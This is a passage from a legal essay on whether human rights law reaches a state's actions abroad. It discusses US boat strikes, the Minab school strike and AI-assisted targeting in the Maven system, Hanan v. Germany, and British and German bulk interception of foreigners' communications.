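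In Saul's view, the third possible justification, national self-defence, fails because smuggling is not an armed attack. In any case, the crews would keep their right to life under human rights law, according to Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025).

### Two civilian aircraft and an advisory opinion

The Inter-American Commission decided a similar case in 1999. On 24 February 1996, a Cuban fighter jet shot down two small unarmed aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Miami exile group that searched the sea for Cubans fleeing on rafts. Four members of the group died. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization found that both attacks took place over international waters. Cuba complained that the group had repeatedly entered Cuban airspace.

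In *Alejandre v. Cuba*, the Commission held that a state's duty to respect human rights continues when its agents exercise power and authority over people outside its territory. It found that the Cuban air force had placed the pilots under its authority, although it had only attacked them and had not forced them to land or boarded their aircraft. The Commission also found that Cuba had violated their right to life, partly because the fighter pilot had not warned them or tried to intercept them in another way.

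There seems to be little reason for the rule to differ for a boat. Both cases involve small civilian craft over or on international waters, an attack without warning, and an attacker that had less forceful means available. But the precedent has weaknesses. Cuba never responded, so the Commission heard no argument against its view of jurisdiction, which it explained in only a few sentences. It also issued a report with recommendations rather than a judgment.

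The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a different approach in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, issued in November 2017 in answer to questions from Colombia about environmental damage. The Court said that people outside a state are within its jurisdiction if there is a causal link between an activity on its territory that damages the environment and a violation of their rights. It reasoned that the state has effective control over the *activity* and can prevent the harm.

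Applying the Court's reasoning to the strikes would shift attention from the boat to the places where officials choose targets, pilots fly aircraft and commanders give orders. It would seem odd if a state had to stop a factory from poisoning people across a border but could deliberately bomb the same people from the same territory. Still, the Court was discussing the environment, and it described jurisdiction abroad as exceptional. It was also interpreting the American Convention, which the United States has not ratified.

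The opinion may matter more for countries that help with the strikes. Isacson and Walsh cite a newspaper report that secret attack aircraft and armed drones have been operating from bases in El Salvador, which has ratified the Convention and accepted the Court's authority to issue binding judgments. If a victim's family could show that a strike was launched from El Salvador, they might argue that El Salvador controlled the activity that killed their relative. Nobody appears to have tried this, and El Salvador would presumably answer that it does not control American aircraft. The nephews in the Ramstein case faced a similar argument in Germany. Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands have taken steps to avoid sharing intelligence that could lead to a strike.

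### The Carranza petition

American forces killed Alejandro Carranza Medina, a 42-year-old Colombian, on 15 September 2025 when they bombed his boat off Colombia's Caribbean coast. His family says he was a fisherman. President Trump said the strike had hit "positively identified" traffickers. *Pittsburgh lawyer files human-rights complaint over boat strike that killed Colombian* (Ward, 2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Daniel Kovalik, filed a petition with the Inter-American Commission at the start of December. The petition names Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as the person responsible. The family invokes the rights to life, equality before the law, legal personality, a fair trial and due process, and wants compensation for the loss of its main earner.

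On 2 December 2025, the day it received the petition, the Commission urged the United States to ensure that its security operations, including those beyond its borders, complied with its human rights obligations. The Commission thereby assumed that such obligations exist abroad. On 13 March 2026, at the request of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), it held a hearing in Guatemala City on the strikes. According to the ACLU's *Legal Experts Underscore Illegality of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026), the ACLU and its allies wanted a declaration that the strikes were unlawful, an investigation, and a special meeting of the affected states.

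This was a general hearing on the policy, although Deslandes (2026), in *US presidency*, presents it as the first hearing of the Carranza complaint. The complaint follows its own procedure, in which the Commission first has to decide whether it is admissible. The Commission had apparently announced no such decision by early December 2026. That would not be unusual, as it took 11 years to find another petition against the United States admissible (IACHR, *Report No. 76/20, Petition 387-09*, 2020).

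American officials attended the March hearing to object to it. In a statement that day, *IACHR Thematic Hearing On U.S. Counternarcotics Operations In The Caribbean*, the State Department's deputy spokesperson (Pigott, 2026) argued that the Commission had no competence because the case was about humanitarian law. He also argued that the ACLU was using the Commission to extract arguments and evidence from the government for two pending American lawsuits. He told the Commission to concentrate instead on individual petitions, some of which had waited for decades, though the Carranza petition is itself an individual petition.

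The first objection has some basis. In *Las Palmeras v. Colombia* (2000), the Inter-American Court held that the inter-American system's bodies may rule on violations of the American Convention but not of the Geneva Conventions. The Commission can still apply human rights law in wartime and use humanitarian law to interpret it. It did so in *Coard v. United States* (1999), a case about people detained during the American invasion of Grenada, after the United States had made much the same objection. The objection also depends on there being an armed conflict, which is disputed, and if a state's own declaration settled that question, the state could avoid the Commission's review by declaring war on the people it kills.

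The United States also regards the American Declaration as a statement of principles that creates no legal duties. The Inter-American Court disagreed in a 1989 advisory opinion, and the Commission's statute allows it to examine complaints against members of the Organization of American States that have not joined the Convention. But a finding for the Carranza family would not bind the United States (Michigan Public, 2025).

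The objection about pending lawsuits is stronger against the petition than against a general hearing, because petitioners normally have to try the domestic courts first. The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadian men who died in a strike on 14 October 2025, are suing the government in Massachusetts. They rely partly on the Death on the High Seas Act, so they may not need to prove that any human rights treaty applies abroad. The government has asked the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge does, the government will find it harder to argue before the Commission that the Carranza family should have sued in the United States.

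The Commission's president, Stuardo Ralón, told The Intercept (*State Department Tells Human Rights Watchdog to Ignore Trump's Extrajudicial Killings*, 2026) that it had taken no steps towards the investigation the ACLU wanted. He said it had no competence to start one on its own initiative in the way proposed, or to assess the proportionality of force in operations that may take place in international waters. The last claim is hard to reconcile with *Alejandre*, in which the Commission assessed such a use of force, although it was acting on a petition. Juan Méndez, a former president of the Commission, suggested that it may fear losing American money, which fell from $2.7 million in 2017 to nothing in 2018. Ralón denied that the United States was pressuring it.

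### Drones and autonomous systems in the campaign

The military has classified which aircraft and munitions it uses. Isacson and Walsh cite the *New York Times*, which concluded from the videos and conversations with military experts that the United States was using both armed MQ-9 Reaper drones and crewed aircraft such as the AC-130J gunship, with glide bombs or laser-guided missiles. Pilots fly Reapers remotely, so the use of these drones does not show that software selects the targets.

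The clearest documented link to autonomous systems predates the strikes. In January 2025 the US Navy's Fourth Fleet used the name Operation Southern Spear for a plan to send robotic boats and aircraft to the region to detect and monitor trafficking. It is not publicly known whether any of them helped find a boat that American forces later destroyed. No published evidence appears to show that AI identified or recommended a target in the campaign. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that a legal officer assesses every strike, but that does not establish how the intelligence that reaches the officer was produced.

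Whether a person or an AI system picked the boat would make little difference to jurisdiction under the impact test, because the crew's deaths are equally direct and foreseeable in both cases. It could matter more for whether a killing was arbitrary. In paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, the Committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life. Neither the Carranza family nor the Commission can check this while the targeting methods remain secret.

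## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and AI-assisted targeting

On the morning of 28 February 2026, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. It was a school day, and the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against the country. Officials have reportedly said that AI played a part in the attack, whereas no public evidence connects AI with the choice of targets in the boat strikes.

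The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, published the fullest investigation so far on 17 September 2026. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article by the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the report at length, says the panel counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and after a brief interval a second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The panel found that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from the attack on the base.

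The mission's September report gives a death toll of at least 156. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues, says about 120 of the dead were children. Earlier figures were higher. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iran's Foreign Ministry claimed that more than 170 pupils had died, which is more than the mission's count of all victims. The mission's figure is probably the most reliable because the mission had six months to investigate.

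According to the Washington human rights organisation DAWN (2026), President Trump said on 8 March that, in his opinion, Iran had hit the school, while his ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, said he would leave the matter to investigators. Three days later, the *New York Times* reported that an American military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not published that investigation.

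### The outdated record

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites satellite images analysed by Amnesty International that show a wall appearing between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, adds that the school had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above years before the attack.

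American databases still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Chennamkulath, summarising a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon inquiry, writes that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database. Middle East Eye cites an earlier *New York Times* report that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

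Under humanitarian law, an attacker who has any doubt about a site should presume that it is civilian, as the University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* explains. But that rule helps only if someone has a doubt, and an officer who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" in an official database may have none. The duty to take precautions is therefore more important here. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the organisation's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the attack could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". The European Court took a similar view of the launcher that shot down Flight MH17, whose operators could not tell an airliner from a military aircraft. Relying on a database that nobody has checked for ten years is comparable,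 at least if the people who use it know how old the entries are.

### How the Maven Smart System produces targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the American company Palantir, grew out of that project and combines image recognition with software for managing targets. The details of the version used against Iran are secret. Public demonstrations and officers' accounts of exercises suggest that it generally works as follows:

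1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and existing databases of known sites, and displays them on one map.
2. Image-recognition software searches the pictures for objects such as missile launchers or vehicles and draws a box around each possible match.
3. An operator compares the match with other information and, if satisfied, nominates it as a target. The system creates a file with coordinates and images. A building that has been in a database for years can enter at this step without any new detection.
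4. The software can rank the nominated targets and suggest which available aircraft or missile should attack each one.
5. Intelligence staff check the target, compare it with a list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, and estimate the likely harm to civilians. A lawyer may advise, and a commander approves or rejects the attack.
6. The system sends the approved target to the unit that will fire.

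The main benefit for the armed forces is speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven in exercises did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

Reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes in step 5, but whether they can depends on what they look at. If the target comes from an old database entry and the reviewer checks it against the same entry, the reviewer will find no discrepancy. A school missing from the list of protected sites will not set off a warning either. A reviewer who opens a recent photograph and sees a playground is much more likely to notice the mistake, but this check takes time, and the system is mainly meant to save time.

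### What is known about the software's part

Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image recognition had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria at the start of that month. The command probably hadn't stopped using such tools before the much larger war with Iran. But the Pentagon has published nothing showing what Maven, or any other AI system, did with the entry for the school.

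Most of what the public knows about the software's role in the strike comes from journalists' accounts of the unpublished inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the findings told Bloomberg that the inquiry had identified outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. "Heavy reliance" could mean anything from trusting a ranked list of targets to reading a database entry in Maven instead of the original file.

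Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is Iranian state media, so its version needs care, though the original reporting was American. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who relied too much on software, whereas CNN's account, if correct, shows commanders overriding a useful warning from it. Both accounts could be true, since people in a hurry may accept a recommended target and also dismiss the warning attached to it.

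Neither account shows that AI selected the school. The underlying error was that nobody had updated the record, and someone could have made the same mistake with a paper file. The software may only have displayed the old entry, or it may have ranked the school highly among hundreds of sites. It may also have held recent images of the playground that nobody had designed it to compare with the database, in which case its designers would bear some of the blame. Livingstone quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but on the public evidence the missiles flew to coordinates that officers had given them.

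### What the UN mission found

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In paragraph 126 of its report, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the mission noted that it had no American replies to its requests for information and no full public account of the Pentagon's inquiry. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission made a similar finding about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, where a missile that scatters tungsten pellets killed 22 people.

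These are findings under humanitarian law. The mission does not appear to have ruled on whether the United States also violated the right to life under the ICCPR, although it found that Iran had committed serious human rights violations against its own people. This may be because the Human Rights Council created the mission in November 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protests, so its human rights work was about the Iranian government from the start. The UN special rapporteur on Iran went further in a report to the Council that mentioned Minab and described attacks on civilians and schools as grave violations of both humanitarian and human rights law.

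Much of the legal commentary also covers only humanitarian law. In March, *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) analysed the strike under the law of armed conflict. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike had violated humanitarian law. Its sequel, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, considered American accountability under the same law.

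The mission could easily have made a case under the Covenant. Anyone who aims a cruise missile at a building during working hours can foresee that people inside will die. That foreseeability meets the impact test even if the attackers expected to kill sailors rather than children. The United States would have replied, as it does about the boat strikes, that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory.

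A finding under the Covenant would also have avoided a difficulty with the war crimes finding, which Opinio Juris called unconvincing and Rona thought needed fuller reasons. An attack is normally indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim at a specific military target, but here the attackers aimed at a particular building, which they apparently mistook for a military one. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The mission's approach has a precedent. The Nation's *UN Accuses US-Allied Forces of War Crimes in Syria* reported that in 2019 a UN commission on Syria, examining strikes by the American-led coalition, took the view that reckless indiscriminate attacks amount to war crimes. But a state can violate the right to life without any individual committing a crime, and it may be enough that its officials failed to take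 precautions they could have taken.

That would still leave open which precautions were feasible, which outsiders can seldom determine without the attacker's files. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. He has a point, because the answer depends on what the attackers knew and could have checked. Human rights law's most useful addition may therefore be a duty to investigate and to tell the families what happened.

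### Hanan v. Germany and the duty to investigate

The Grand Chamber of the European Court considered this duty in *Hanan v. Germany* in February 2021, less than four weeks after its ruling on the war in Georgia. In September 2009, Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz in Afghanistan. A German colonel ordered two American aircraft to bomb them. An informant had repeatedly said that only insurgents were there, but villagers had come to collect fuel. The strike killed Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 8 and 12. Nobody established the exact death toll, though Germany later paid $5,000 each for 91 dead and 11 injured.

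German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010. They concluded that the colonel had believed he was attacking only insurgents and therefore lacked the intent required for a war crime. Mr Hanan complained to the European Court only about the investigation, so the Court did not have to decide whether the victims were within German jurisdiction when the bombs fell.

The Court held that opening an investigation into deaths abroad does not by itself oblige a state to investigate effectively, because such a rule might discourage governments from opening any. It found that three "special features" of the case created a sufficient link to Germany. Humanitarian law required Germany to investigate a possible war crime by its own forces, German law required its prosecutors to do so, and an agreement on foreign troops legally prevented the Afghan authorities from prosecuting German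 soldiers. Three judges disagreed that these features were enough.

The judges then unanimously found that Germany had investigated adequately. Prosecutors had been able to compare the colonel's account with recordings of his radio traffic and thermal images from the aircraft. The Court accepted that the prosecutors did not need an exact number of victims, because the colonel's criminal liability depended on what he had believed when he gave the order.

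The United States is not bound by the European Convention, but *Hanan* shows how the same reasoning might apply to Minab. American forces have a duty under humanitarian law to investigate possible war crimes by their members. Unlike in *Hanan*, no agreement bars the local authorities from prosecuting Americans for a crime on Iranian territory, but they cannot reach the suspects or their files. The Court gave weight to a similar practical obstacle in its ruling on the Georgian war, although Russia had also taken control of some of the territory soon after the deaths. On a strict reading, Minab would meet only part of the *Hanan* test. The Human Rights Committee would not need such special features, because under the impact test the killings themselves are within the state's jurisdiction and the duty to investigate follows.

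The European Court of Human Rights expects an investigation to be prompt, independent of the people involved, and capable of establishing the facts and identifying those responsible. The victims' families must be able to take part as far as they need to, and the public must be able to scrutinise the result. In *Al-Skeini*, the Court added that investigators may have to examine how others planned and controlled the operation, as well as the actions of the person who fired. The Court allows for the difficulty of working in a war zone, but still expects investigators to handle evidence carefully. The Netherlands lost the *Jaloud* case partly because metal fragments from the victim's body had gone missing and because nobody had stopped the officer who fired from talking to other witnesses before his interview.

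The Pentagon may have investigated the Minab strike thoroughly, but the families and the public cannot tell while the results are secret. The investigators' independence is also uncertain because they work for the organisation they are investigating. They could legitimately withhold some details, such as how a satellite works, but they would have little justification for withholding the date of the information about the school.

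The German investigation is an imperfect model for cases involving AI. It focused mostly on what one officer believed, which made sense because he had spoken to an intelligence source through his staff and watched the video himself. At Minab, the commander may have sincerely believed what the screen showed. If so, an inquiry limited to his beliefs would clear him without examining the people who left the record out of date or decided how much time reviewers would have.

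### Evidence from a targeting system

An inquiry into Minab that met the *Al-Skeini* standard would need several kinds of evidence from the software:

- **Logs.** These should record who opened the target file, changed it, approved it or dismissed a warning, and when. They could show whether CNN's account is right.
- **Dates of the data.** Investigators would need to know when someone last confirmed the school's entry, when the satellite took the most recent image of it, and whether users could see either date.
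- **The recommendations people saw.** A saved copy of the screen would be better than a later reconstruction, because both the software and the database may have changed since. It should include the target's rank and any alternative the system suggested.
- **Time spent on review.** Twenty seconds would suggest that the reviewer had only confirmed the recommendation. A longer time proves less, since a file can stay open while its reader does something else. Investigators should therefore also check which images the reviewer opened.
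- **Access to the supplier.** Palantir or another contractor may be the only one able to explain why the software ranked one site above another. Investigators would need its engineers, test results and records of earlier errors, and the exact version in use on 28 February.

Investigators would also need figures for the system as a whole, because one approved file cannot show how many entries in the database were outdated. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for civilian uses of AI, describes a hiring system in which a manager judges whether the software is right about an individual applicant, while a technician monitors how it performs overall. In a targeting cell, the officer approving a strike does the manager's job. The technician's job goes undone unless someone else regularly compares old entries with new images.

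An earlier American attack on Iranian civilians shows how machine records can correct witnesses' accounts. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew said the aircraft had been descending towards them, but tapes from the ship's combat system showed US Navy investigators that it had been climbing. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have relied heavily on the crew's memories.

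It is unclear whether the Pentagon requires its suppliers to keep comparable records for AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests the Pentagon's purchasing rules on an imaginary programme called Targeting AI. Official policy calls for accountability and human control, but the rules include no fixed check, before the programme enters its execution phase, that people can exercise that control. A system could therefore satisfy the rules and still leave investigators with too little information.

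### Does it matter that AI was involved?

Many military lawyers would say that the software makes no legal difference. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual states that the law of war imposes obligations on people, not weapons. On this view, a commander who approved an attack on a school is in the same legal position whether the recommendation came from Maven or a sergeant. The state is responsible for his decision, and a court would ask whether he and his staff took feasible precautions.

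This argument is right that people are responsible, and it is a useful answer to any official who blames the computer. It also fits the evidence, since the worst mistake at Minab seems to have been a failure to update a record. But the software still affects what a court should expect of the people who used it. If Maven does in minutes what used to take a large staff days, commanders can use some of the saved time for checking, which makes it harder to argue that another look at the school was not feasible. The attackers also chose when the war would begin, so their planners have less excuse for a compressed timeline than a crew under fire would.

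AI can also make an attack harder to investigate. An investigator can ask a sergeant why he marked a building on a map but cannot question software in the same way, and an explanation the software generates afterwards may not reflect how it produced the ranking. The reasons may be spread across a database, a statistical model and the choices of several contractors, and much of this may be lost unless someone arranged to save it before the attack. So even if AI leaves the commander's duties unchanged, a state that wants to be able to investigate must do more in advance.

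### Where the families can turn

No human rights court can hear a claim by the Minab families against the United States. The United States has not joined the European or African human rights systems, so their courts have no power over it, and it has never accepted the authority of the Inter-American Court. Asia has no regional human rights court. Because the United States has not joined the Optional Protocol, the Human Rights Committee cannot take individual complaints against it either.

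The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights is the nearest alternative. It has ruled on a complaint by an Algerian whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay, so the families' nationality would probably not be an obstacle. But the Commission would first have to decide whether a missile strike in Iran brings people under US authority and control. Even if it ruled for the families, it could only make recommendations.

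Iran itself has few legal options. It sued the United States at the ICJ over Flight 655 under civil aviation treaties, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. Those treaties do not cover an attack on a school, and the United States has withdrawn from a 1955 friendship treaty that Iran used in other cases. The ICCPR has a procedure for complaints between states, which the United States has accepted but Iran has not. Another country that has accepted it could in theory complain about Minab, but states have shown almost no interest in using the procedure.

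Neither country has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on Iranian territory, but the court could then also investigate Iranian officials for the crimes against humanity that the UN mission attributed to their government.

American courts are unlikely to help. A court in Washington dismissed the bin Ali Jaber family's case over the drone strike in Yemen as a political question, and Congress has kept the government immune from damages claims for wartime combat and for injuries suffered abroad. The remaining option is the military's own procedures. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) told the Human Rights Council that the United States should investigate the attack as a war crime, but earlier military inquiries are not encouraging. After American forces bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people,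 the military disciplined 16 of its members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. After an air strike in Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, the military released only a two-page summary of its later review.

The UN mission can question survivors and name those it thinks responsible, but it cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The UN Human Rights Council scheduled a discussion of the mission's report for 21 September 2026. Member states could extend the mission's work or call for compensation, but they cannot make the Pentagon hand over its logs.

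Congress has more power to obtain evidence. Its committees can hold hearings, demand documents from the Pentagon and Palantir, and make funding for Maven conditional on better records. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had to report to Congress each year on civilians killed in its operations. A congressional inquiry could require officials to say how old the information about the school was and how long anyone spent checking it, but it would not give the families a judgment or a right to take part.

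## British and German interception of foreigners' communications

The families in Minab have no court that can hear a claim against the United States. A foreigner is in a better position to bring a claim against a European state that intercepts their emails, at least if the state does so on its own territory.

Britain has unusual access to messages between foreigners. In 2015 David Anderson, then the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported an estimate that 10% to 25% of the world's international telephone and internet traffic crossed Britain in undersea cables. An email travels in packets that take whichever route is quickest or cheapest, so a message from Florida to Berlin may pass through Britain without the sender or recipient knowing.

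### Two researchers in Florida and Berlin

Joshua Wieder is an American IT professional in Florida who has worked for data centres and news organisations. Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian living in Berlin, researches surveillance and has published with *Der Spiegel* and The Intercept. Both thought their work and contacts might have led GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to intercept their messages. They used a form from the campaign group Privacy International to complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the British intelligence agencies. More than 600 people sent similar complaints.

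In May 2016 the tribunal refused to consider the two men's human rights claims. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and correspondence, but the tribunal held that Britain did not owe this protection to people outside its territory whose messages to each other merely passed through it. The tribunal checked their complaints under British law and wrote that it had made no determination in their favour. Such a letter can mean either that the agencies had done nothing to the person or that they had acted lawfully, and the law did not let the tribunal say which.

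The men then applied to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the court decided for the first time whether a state has jurisdiction over people abroad whose electronic messages it intercepts.

### Where an interception takes place

The British government argued that a person's private life is inseparable from the person, so any interference with Mr Guarnieri's privacy happened in Berlin, even if its cause was in Britain. It said GCHQ did not control him, and did not fully control his messages, since they continued to the recipient. It thought the men were repeating the argument, rejected in *Banković*, that anyone harmed by a state's act is within that state's jurisdiction.

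The applicants replied that Britain had acted on its own soil. They also pointed out that, oddly, the government's view meant Britain would owe a British resident no duty under the Convention when it intercepted his messages during a week abroad, but would owe him one when it analysed the same messages after his return.

To decide where the interference took place, the Court used a description of bulk interception from its 2021 judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The process has four stages:

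1. The agency intercepts a stream of communications and stores it for a time, together with data about who contacted whom and when.
2. Computers search the stored material using selectors, such as an email address or a phone number.
3. Analysts examine the results.
4. The agency keeps the material and uses it, for example in a report that it shares with another government.

The Court regarded the first stage as a fairly minor interference, and the searching, examination and use as the main one. As far as it knew, British agencies did all of this in Britain. It compared this to a search of a house whose owner is abroad, and said nobody could seriously suggest that such a search falls outside the territorial jurisdiction of the state where the house stands. It also cited an earlier case in which German magazines had published photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. The Court had treated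 the harm to her privacy as happening in Germany, where readers saw the pictures, although she lived in France.

The interference with the two men's privacy had therefore happened in Britain and fell within Britain's territorial jurisdiction. As a result, the Court did not have to rule on the applicants' alternative argument that surveillance amounts to authority and control over a person.

The comparison with a house refutes the government's claim that a person's privacy is always located where the person is. It fits intercepted email less well, because a homeowner chooses which country his house is in, whereas Mr Guarnieri did not choose to send his communications through a British cable. A closer comparison is a letter that officials open at a sorting office as it passes through the country, and it leads to the same result.

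A bigger difficulty is that Article 1 protects *people* within a state's jurisdiction, and the Court looked at where the interference happened, not where the people were. In *Banković*, the applicants had also relied on what officials did inside Europe, and lost because the victims were elsewhere. The likely distinction is that a missile causes harm where it lands, while the Court thinks reading a message causes harm where someone reads it. As a result, Britain must respect a man's privacy when GCHQ searches his emails from a building in England, but it is unclear whether it must respect his right to life if it then uses those emails to aim a missile at him abroad. The judgment is still more useful than the Human Rights Committee's impact test to a person on whom a state has only compiled a file, because that test covers only the right to life.

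Mr Wieder and Mr Guarnieri had to show only that their personal situation put them at potential risk, which the British tribunal had already accepted, and did not have to prove that GCHQ had read anything. Britain admitted that its old rules had breached Article 8, and the men asked for no compensation beyond a finding of the breach.

### End-to-end safeguards

In *Big Brother Watch*, the Grand Chamber accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the start, when the agency defines the operation's aim and scope. The agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. Independent supervisors must oversee the operation, and it must be open to review afterwards. The law must also set out the permitted grounds for interception, how analysts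 select and examine material, when they must destroy it, and what precautions they must take before sharing it.

The British rules failed on three points. A minister approved the warrants without any independent check. Warrant applications did not have to list the categories of selectors. And an analyst could search for a particular individual, for instance by email address, without anyone in the agency first authorising that selector.

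The Strasbourg judgment on the two researchers concerned only the old rules, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has replaced. A minister still issues bulk interception warrants, but a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must now approve them, which provides the independent check that was missing. A warrant must also list the operational purposes for which analysts may select messages. This does not fully meet the Court's demand, because a purpose such as preventing terrorism does not show whether analysts will search by name, phone number or language. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 and, among other changes, relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

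### Hacking, bought data and material from allies

**Hacking.** If GCHQ plants malware on a phone in Berlin and copies its messages, the comparison with the house favours the British government, because the phone is in Germany. Privacy International and others challenged British powers to interfere with equipment abroad, but in 2020 the European Court rejected their complaint without deciding this question, because they had not finished their case in the British courts. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote in 2015 that a computer remains in the territory of the country where it stands even if another state gains access to it remotely. It added that a state is clearly acting within its own jurisdiction when it processes and analyses material it has collected abroad.

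These positions suggest that the phone's owner could complain about what GCHQ did with the copies in Britain, but would probably need the person test to complain about the break-in itself. Media Defence, an organisation that supports journalists, had urged the Court to treat hacking a journalist's device like physically overpowering the journalist to get the same information. The Court did not need to respond to that argument. Its lack of a response matters most when the malware sends nothing back to Britain, for example when it deletes a journalist's files, because Britain would then have no copies to examine.

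An agency that buys location records from an advertising company doesn't intercept anything, but it searches and uses the records at home. The Court considers those steps the most intrusive, so jurisdiction should be fairly easy to establish. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion for the German civil rights group GFF, addresses the separate question of whether the purchase is lawful. He proposes asking whether the agency could lawfully have collected the data itself. If it could not, buying the data would let it avoid the rules on collection.

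Mr Wieder and Mr Guarnieri had also complained that Britain might receive their messages from foreign agencies. They dropped this complaint after *Big Brother Watch*, in which the Grand Chamber found no violation in the British rules on such material. In its view, the receiving state answers for requesting, storing and using the material, but not for the interception itself. This division works tolerably well for emails. But if an ally sends only a list of names that its software has produced, the receiving state answers for hardly any of the process, and its officials may not know how the names were selected.

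Cloud computing could create a similar problem because the Court relied on its understanding that each step took place in Britain. A government that searched messages on rented servers in another country could argue that the search happened there, although that argument would not cover an analyst reading the results in Britain.

### The German ruling of May 2020

The German Constitutional Court had already reached a broader result through more direct reasoning. Journalists, many of whom reported on human rights violations in war zones and authoritarian states, challenged a 2016 law that allowed the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) to tap communications networks and search foreigners' messages with selectors. The BND had to filter out and delete messages involving Germans or people in Germany, but foreigners abroad had no such protection.

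On 19 May 2020 the court ruled that the constitution's fundamental rights bind German authorities abroad. Those rights protect people whenever the German state acts in a way that might endanger them, "irrespective of where and towards whom it does so". The judges reasoned that protection would otherwise lag behind the state's growing reach, and that states could undermine it by working together. They noted that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet settled the issue, and that the Convention allows a country to give more protection than it requires.

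The BND must therefore respect a phone owner's rights wherever it hacks the phone, so German law does not have the gap left by the Strasbourg judgment. The Federal Constitutional Court limited its conclusion to rights against interference by the German state itself. When the danger comes from another state, the narrower test from the Ramstein case applies.

The court allowed bulk interception of foreigners but told parliament to limit the volume of data and the routes that the BND may tap, protect the confidential communications of journalists and lawyers, and control what the BND shares with foreign agencies. It also required continuous independent oversight, partly by a body resembling a court. The government responded with the draft law published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021). The resulting law created the Independent Control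 Council, which began work in 2022. Its senior members, who come from the highest federal courts and the federal prosecution service, check important measures in advance, while a separate branch inspects the BND's work.

These limits apply to a large operation. The researcher Thorsten Wetzling says in interface's *Reform of foreign and military intelligence readout* that in 2020 the BND was already collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at DE-CIX, the internet exchange in Frankfurt.

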